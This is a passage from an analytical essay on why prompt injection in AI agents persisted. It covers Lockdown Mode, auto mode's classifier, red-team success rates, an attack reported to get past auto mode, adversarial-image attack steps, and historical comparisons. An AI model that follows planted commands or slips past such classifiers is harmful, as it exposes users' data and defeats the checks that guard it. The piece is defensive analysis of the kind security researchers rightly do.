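In February 2026, OpenAI introduced a strong form of containment, an optional setting described in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). It was available at first to organisations such as large companies and universities, and from 4 June to personal accounts. With the setting on, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so it sends no live requests to outside sites. Agent mode, deep research and file downloads are off, and replies cannot include images.

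These limits are ordinary code, so they hold whatever a planted command gets the model to write. They don't stop injections from reaching the model. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, a command hidden in an uploaded file could still produce a wrong answer. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and users can turn the setting off for a single chat. In company accounts, administrators decide which connected apps stay available, and OpenAI warns that these apps can still leak data.

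OpenAI said most users don't need Lockdown Mode. Stuckey, its security chief, wrote that the mode "has some tradeoffs on functionality and utility" that were worthwhile for people at higher risk. Willison welcomed the mode, but pointed out that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief.

Lockdown Mode protects the user's data mainly by switching the agent off, so a customer who wants an agent to read and answer mail has to give up that protection.

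### Auto mode

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked the user by default to approve risky commands. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans would use an automatic check instead. Probes scan what the agent reads, and a classifier blocks tool calls that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at outsiders. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

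The main reason Anthropic gave was that people were bad at judging which commands to approve. Users approved 97% of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 people and replaced one request in each session with the text of a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better.

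Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on. But attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against the same models with no safeguards, so almost all of the resistance in this test came from the models. An automatic reviewer like auto mode's had a clearer effect on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's version of the reviewer.

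The attackers had optimised their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so this was a static test of the newer models. Ten tries at one scenario also don't count as ten independent tests. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample, as many as 4% of similar scenarios could be vulnerable. In a separate exercise with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier missed 12% of deliberately difficult attacks before improvements and still missed 7% afterwards.

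Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and later in August he relayed Rehberger's claim that an attack he had found got past auto mode 80% of the time. The attack got the agent to run an attacker's code without the model ever following a planted command, so it wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense. Willison endorsed Rehberger's advice to run unattended coding agents in an isolated environment with restricted network access and no passwords or keys within reach.

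Auto mode is better than relying on a tired user, but it isn't containment, because its classifier can be wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that the system "does not eliminate risk" and recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Even so, Anthropic made it the default, and in October announced the same change for most Claude apps. OpenAI's stricter limits remained a setting that users had to find and turn on.

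### Profit, users' needs or immature tools

Immature tools are a good explanation for the slow adoption of containment in general-purpose agents, at least until 2025. Before CaMeL, the best-known design had a serious security flaw. CaMeL fixed it but failed at many tasks, and it needed a special interpreter and policies for each set of tools. *A2AS* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, adds that developers would have to restructure their applications, which may be impractical in many cases. CaMeL also writes its program in advance, which works for fetching mail and sending a reminder, but a browser agent often has to read a page before it can know what to click next. Atlas would have been a much weaker product if its choices had been fixed in advance, so OpenAI had no ready-made remedy for it.

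Users' needs are harder to separate from vendors' choices. Many Claude Code users switched off the approval checks themselves, which suggests they would also have resented stricter limits. But they were reacting to constant interruptions, and they might not have minded a limit that worked silently. Most people keep the default settings, so a vendor that leaves protection off by default has in effect decided for them.

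Profit helps explain which protections became defaults. Vendors adopted containment where it took little away from users. Anthropic, for example, restricted the addresses that Claude's web tool could open. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode removes features that people pay for, and OpenAI made it optional. The incentive argument predicts this pattern, but a vendor that cared only about its users could have made the same choice if it judged that most of them valued the features more than the protection. The evidence doesn't show which motive mattered more.

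Immaturity is a much weaker excuse for narrow agents. Cline's agent only had to sort bug reports, but it could also run commands. A model that could only choose a label from a fixed list would have been enough for the sorting, and a planted command could then have produced only a wrong label. Willison had described this restriction in 2023, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had published it as a pattern months before the attack. It required no new research or special interpreter. Cline had little to gain commercially from letting a sorting agent run commands, so convenience and inattention explain the choice better than profit does.

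## Which explanation fits: comparison cases and predictions

All four suspected causes were present throughout the history of prompt injection, so that history alone can't show which of them kept the problem unsolved. Older security problems help, because some of them lasted even though one or more of these causes was absent.

### SQL injection, where a boundary existed

Programmers have long had a clean way to prevent SQL injection. *Reaction to New Security Threat Class* (Elovici and Rokach, 2014) dates the first report of the attack to 1998. In June 2004 MySQL, a database that many websites use, introduced prepared statements, which make parameterised queries possible. From then on at the latest, anyone building a website on MySQL could keep data separate from commands by writing queries slightly differently.

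Twenty years later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI were still asking software companies to do this. *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (CISA and FBI, 2024) responded to a criminal campaign that exploited an SQL injection flaw in a file-transfer program. The security firm Emsisoft counted 2,769 affected organisations and almost 95 million affected people, according to *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (Security Boulevard, 2024). Nobody has traced nearly that much harm to prompt injection.

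David C gives the usual account of how SQL injection declined. Attacks peaked around 2010, a decade of break-ins and leaks led to better defaults, and websites now rarely have the flaw. The published figures only partly support this account, and they measure flaws rather than attacks.

The figures for the years before the supposed peak are mixed. SQL injection was the second most reported type of flaw in 2005 and 2006, according to MITRE's *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE*. *Security Trend Analysis with CVE Topic Models* (2010), which analysed 39,393 published flaws, found that SQL injection was still rising at the end of 2009. But *WASC 2008 Statistics* (Siles, 2009) reports that the number of sites with widespread SQL injection fell by 13% between 2007 and 2008, in data from more than 12,000 websites. Websites may have started to improve while researchers were still finding more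 flaws in published software.

SQL injection declined slowly after its peak. Veracode, which scans software for flaws, found it in 32% of web applications between early 2011 and mid-2012, and by then an earlier decline had stalled (Dark Reading, *The Long Road to Secure Applications*, 2013). eWeek reported Veracode's rate as 32.2% in 2017 and 27.5% in 2018, and a later edition of Veracode's *State of Software Security* gives 28%. The mix of applications changes from year to year, so small differences mean little, but the rate didn't collapse.

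SQL injection also ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third a year earlier. The number of recorded SQL injection flaws rose by almost 1,000, though MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) notes that the total number of recorded flaws also grew and that the counting method had changed. David C could still be right about websites, because these records mostly concern software products and OWASP (2025) describes SQL injection as rare but severe.

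Accounts differ on why companies kept shipping a flaw they knew how to prevent. CISA and the FBI blame both developers' inattention and business decisions whose consequences fall on customers. An editor's note in *Secure by Design Alert* (2024), from the security training organisation SANS, concludes that "Ship Fast" will always beat "Secure by Design". In *Safe Coding* (2025), Kern, a Google engineer, puts more weight on how easy the mistake is to make, because whether code is safe can depend on facts scattered across a large program, which no single developer can keep track of. Kern says that educating developers and finding bugs afterwards did not reduce such flaws enough. Google instead built the safe method into the tools its programmers use, and *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* reports near-zero rates for some common types of flaw across hundreds of the company's applications.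 That is Google's own account, but it fits David C's point about defaults.

SQL injection is therefore evidence that a missing boundary is not the only reason such problems persist. It gives some support to the commercial-pressure explanation, but inattention and error-prone tools could also explain the same facts.

Prompt injection differs from SQL injection in that a careful programmer in 2005 could fully protect a website's database queries, while no developer in 2026 could fully protect an agent that reads and sends mail. A remedy for prompt injection might also spread faster, because a few companies train the models behind most agents, whereas owners had to correct SQL queries in thousands of separate programs. But developers would still have to put each text in the right slot of the new model. One who pasted a stranger's email into the instruction slot would repeat the mistake of programmers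 who pasted surnames into queries.

The dates also show that four years is not long for a security problem to stay unsolved. Four years after the first report of SQL injection, MySQL still had no prepared statements. Elovici and Rokach found that the first related patent application came after six years, and they estimate that a new type of threat typically goes two or three years without an effective product. Patents are a crude measure, and their paper dates the first SQL injection incident to 1996 in one place and 1998 in another. Still, how long prompt injection lasted needs less explaining than why even careful developers had no complete remedy by 2026.

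### Adversarial images, where nothing is a command

An image classifier is a model that labels pictures. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. The picture contains no command, so the failure cannot come from confusing instructions with data. Commercial pressure was also weak, since most defences came from researchers who had no product to launch.

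Testing was poor at first, but it improved. Nasr and colleagues recount that researchers found cheap programs that broke image defences more reliably than any person could. The best-known method, projected gradient descent, works as follows:

1. It uses the model's weights to calculate how a change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error.
2. It moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the error.
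3. It pulls back any pixel that has moved further than the attacker's limit allows.
4. It repeats these steps until the label changes or the budget runs out.

In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published an influential paper on defences that gave a false sense of security, and researchers came to expect a new defence to be tested against attacks adapted to it. Many defences still failed, and Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences.

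One approach did give meaningful protection. Training on a fixed stock of altered pictures had failed quickly against new attacks, so researchers ran the attack inside the training loop, against the model as it stood at that moment. The training looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every change in δ no larger than ε

where x is a picture, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change to the pixels, ε is the limit on that change, L is the classifier's error and E is the average over the training pictures. The inner part finds the most damaging change, and the outer part adjusts the weights to withstand it.

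Training on altered pictures protects a classifier only against the kind of change used in training. Even against that kind, it labels far fewer pictures correctly than it does when the pictures are unaltered. More than a decade of research has reduced the problem of adversarial images but not solved it.

The image case shows that a learned model can stay easy to fool even when no boundary is missing, commercial pressure is low and testing has improved. The judgement explanation doesn't fit well either, since the altered pictures don't deceive people. The most likely cause is that a model learns from a limited number of examples, and an attacker can search for inputs unlike any of them. Pant and colleagues made the same point about the wording of planted commands. If this is right, a boundary that a language model learns only through training would have the same weakness.

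Better testing helped with images because it showed researchers which approach to keep. That approach resembles PIPETTE's training, in which an automated attacker keeps producing new attacks for the agent to learn from.

But language models differ from image classifiers for both attackers and defenders. An attacker can't change text by tiny amounts, because it changes in whole words, and skilled people still outdo automated attacks. Image researchers could also agree on a limit, ε, for how much an attacker may alter an image, whereas nobody can say how much a planted email may differ from an ordinary one. Defenders of agents can fall back on containment, which image researchers lacked.

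### Telephone signalling, where separation worked

From the 1950s, American long-distance exchanges controlled one another by sending tones down the same line that carried the conversation. A caller who could produce the right tones could take over the line and call anywhere for free. Hobbyists known as phone phreaks built small devices to produce the tones. AT&T, which ran most of the network, prosecuted offenders and monitored lines for suspicious tones, but the fraud continued.

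Starting in the mid-1970s, AT&T moved its control signals to a separate data network that callers could not reach from a handset. After the move, a tone played into the telephone was only a sound the other person heard. This type of fraud disappeared over many years as the new equipment spread.

This case is the best historical support for the missing-boundary explanation. AT&T had few competitors for most of the period, and the free calls cost it money directly, so it bore nearly all the harm (s was close to 1 in the earlier inequality). The fraud still lasted about two decades, presumably because replacing the exchanges was expensive. Policing the fraud helped much less than removing the shared channel did.

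However, an agent that pays invoices has to take their contents into account, while a telephone exchange can carry a conversation without understanding it and a database can store a surname without acting on its meaning.

Criminals later exploited the separate signalling network, where phone companies largely trust one another's messages. They gained access and sent false messages that diverted texts, including login codes from banks. The false messages had the correct form and came through the correct channel, like the forged rent notice that a perfect boundary would let through.

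### How an observation can favour an explanation

The record of prompt injection itself can also separate the explanations, if each one leads us to expect different things. An observation favours whichever explanation made it more likely. For two explanations A and B, the rule is

odds of A over B afterwards = odds beforehand × P(observation | A) / P(observation | B)

where P(observation | A) is the probability of seeing the observation if A is the main reason the problem lasted. If A gives the observation a probability of 80% and B gives it 20%, seeing it makes A four times as likely relative to B as it was before. If both give it 80%, the odds don't change, however dramatic the observation is.

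In the table below, "expected" means the observation is probable if the explanation is the main cause, "unexpected" means it is improbable, and "silent" means the explanation gives no reason to expect the observation or to rule it out. Several causes can operate together, but the marks treat each explanation as if it acted alone, because a combination of all four could account for almost any observation.

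| Observation | Missing boundary | Commercial pressure | Weak testing | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates fell without a new architecture | Unexpected: the models still had no boundary | Silent: it predicts too little work on defence, not none | Expected: developers had begun training against automated attackers | Silent: the published rates mostly count planted commands, not lies |
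| Rates differ about tenfold between laboratories with similar models | Unexpected: none of the models has a boundary | Expected: companies choose how much to spend on defence | Expected: better test attacks lead to better training | Silent: all agents face the same task, but some could handle it better |
| Research defences collapse under adaptive attack | Expected: training covers only some wordings | Silent: it concerns companies' choices | Expected: static tests had hidden the weakness | Expected: a plausible lie is hard to filter out |
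| Defences built without a commercial motive fail too | Expected: academics' models have no boundary either | Unexpected: people with nothing to sell should have found a fix | Expected: academics used the same static attacks | Expected: the task is no easier for academics |
| Containment works but stays optional | Silent: it concerns the model, not the code around it | Expected: strict limits remove features that sell | Silent: containment doesn't rely on recognising attacks | Expected: limits obstruct tasks that depend on untrusted text |
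| Some attacks still succeed | Expected: nothing rules them out | Expected: vendors spend too little on defence | Expected: developers still miss some attacks | Expected: people still fall for fraud |
| Confirmed losses are small | Silent: it concerns whether attacks can work, not how often criminals use them | Expected: large losses would have made launching less attractive | Silent: it concerns how people measure defences | Silent: the harm also depends on what agents control |

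All four explanations predicted that attacks would still succeed, so the row about them has the same mark in every column and favours none of the explanations. New successful attacks therefore don't prove that models need a boundary, though people often cite them as proof.

### Marks that are open to dispute

The two "unexpected" marks for the missing-boundary explanation apply only to its strong claim, that no amount of training can make a current model safe. The weak claim, that nobody can guarantee safety, is consistent with attack success rates falling and differing between laboratories. Under that claim, both marks would be "silent".

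This change matters a great deal because the missing-boundary and weak-testing explanations have the same marks in the other five rows. Suppose "expected" means a probability of 80%, "silent" 50% and "unexpected" 20%. With the marks as they stand, each of the first two rows favours weak testing by 4 to 1, or 16 to 1 together if the rows are independent. With the weak claim, each row favours weak testing by only 1.6 to 1, or about 2.6 to 1 together. The probabilities are invented, but any reasonable choice would show that most of weak testing's lead depends on which version of the missing-boundary explanation it is compared with.

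The marks for the weak-testing explanation may also be too high. Four of the seven observations are test results, so it has more chances to do well than an explanation about companies or users. It would also have predicted falling attack success rates whether or not models had really improved, because a developer that trains on a fixed set of attacks will report lower rates on that set. It therefore deserves little credit for predicting the fall. Outside tests by Gray Swan suggest that much of the fall is real, but many of the attacks in those tests also date from before the models they were used on.

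In the containment row, however, the rating for weak testing should perhaps be "expected" instead of "silent", because static tests made a simple filter look better than CaMeL.

The commercial-pressure explanation has the same kind of problem as the missing-boundary one. Its "unexpected" mark for failed academic defences assumes that commercial pressure prevented a fix. If pressure only spread agents to more people before a fix existed, those failures are no surprise and the mark becomes "silent".

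Two of its "expected" marks are also doubtful. If buyers can't tell secure agents from insecure ones, all vendors have the same reason to spend too little, and the explanation no longer predicts a tenfold difference between laboratories. Small losses could also count against it, because if companies had recklessly exposed millions of people, we might expect more victims by now, unless most thefts go unnoticed.

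The most doubtful mark for the judgement explanation is "silent" in the row on falling success rates. It should be "expected" if better judgement caused much of the fall, as PIPETTE's results suggest it could have. But the same evidence would weaken the claim that deception keeps the success rate above some minimum, at least until attackers switch from planted commands to false facts.

The rows on research defences and on defences built without a commercial motive also overlap. Most of the academic defences that failed are among the twelve that Nasr and colleagues broke, so counting both rows in full counts one set of experiments twice. Merging the rows would help the commercial-pressure explanation most, because it has no "expected" mark in either row and its only "unexpected" mark in the table is in one of them.

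All of these marks are also subject to hindsight bias, because the observations came first and it is easy to find a reason why an explanation would have predicted something that has already happened. Dated predictions offer a partial check. In September 2022 Willison doubted that more AI could reliably stop prompt injection, and in April 2023 he warned that an attacker would find whatever a 95% effective defence let through. He made both predictions before the 2025 tests that broke the twelve defences, so the missing-boundary explanation's "expected" mark in that row is better justified than most. Nobody appears to have predicted in 2022 that attack success rates would fall so far in models of the same basic design.
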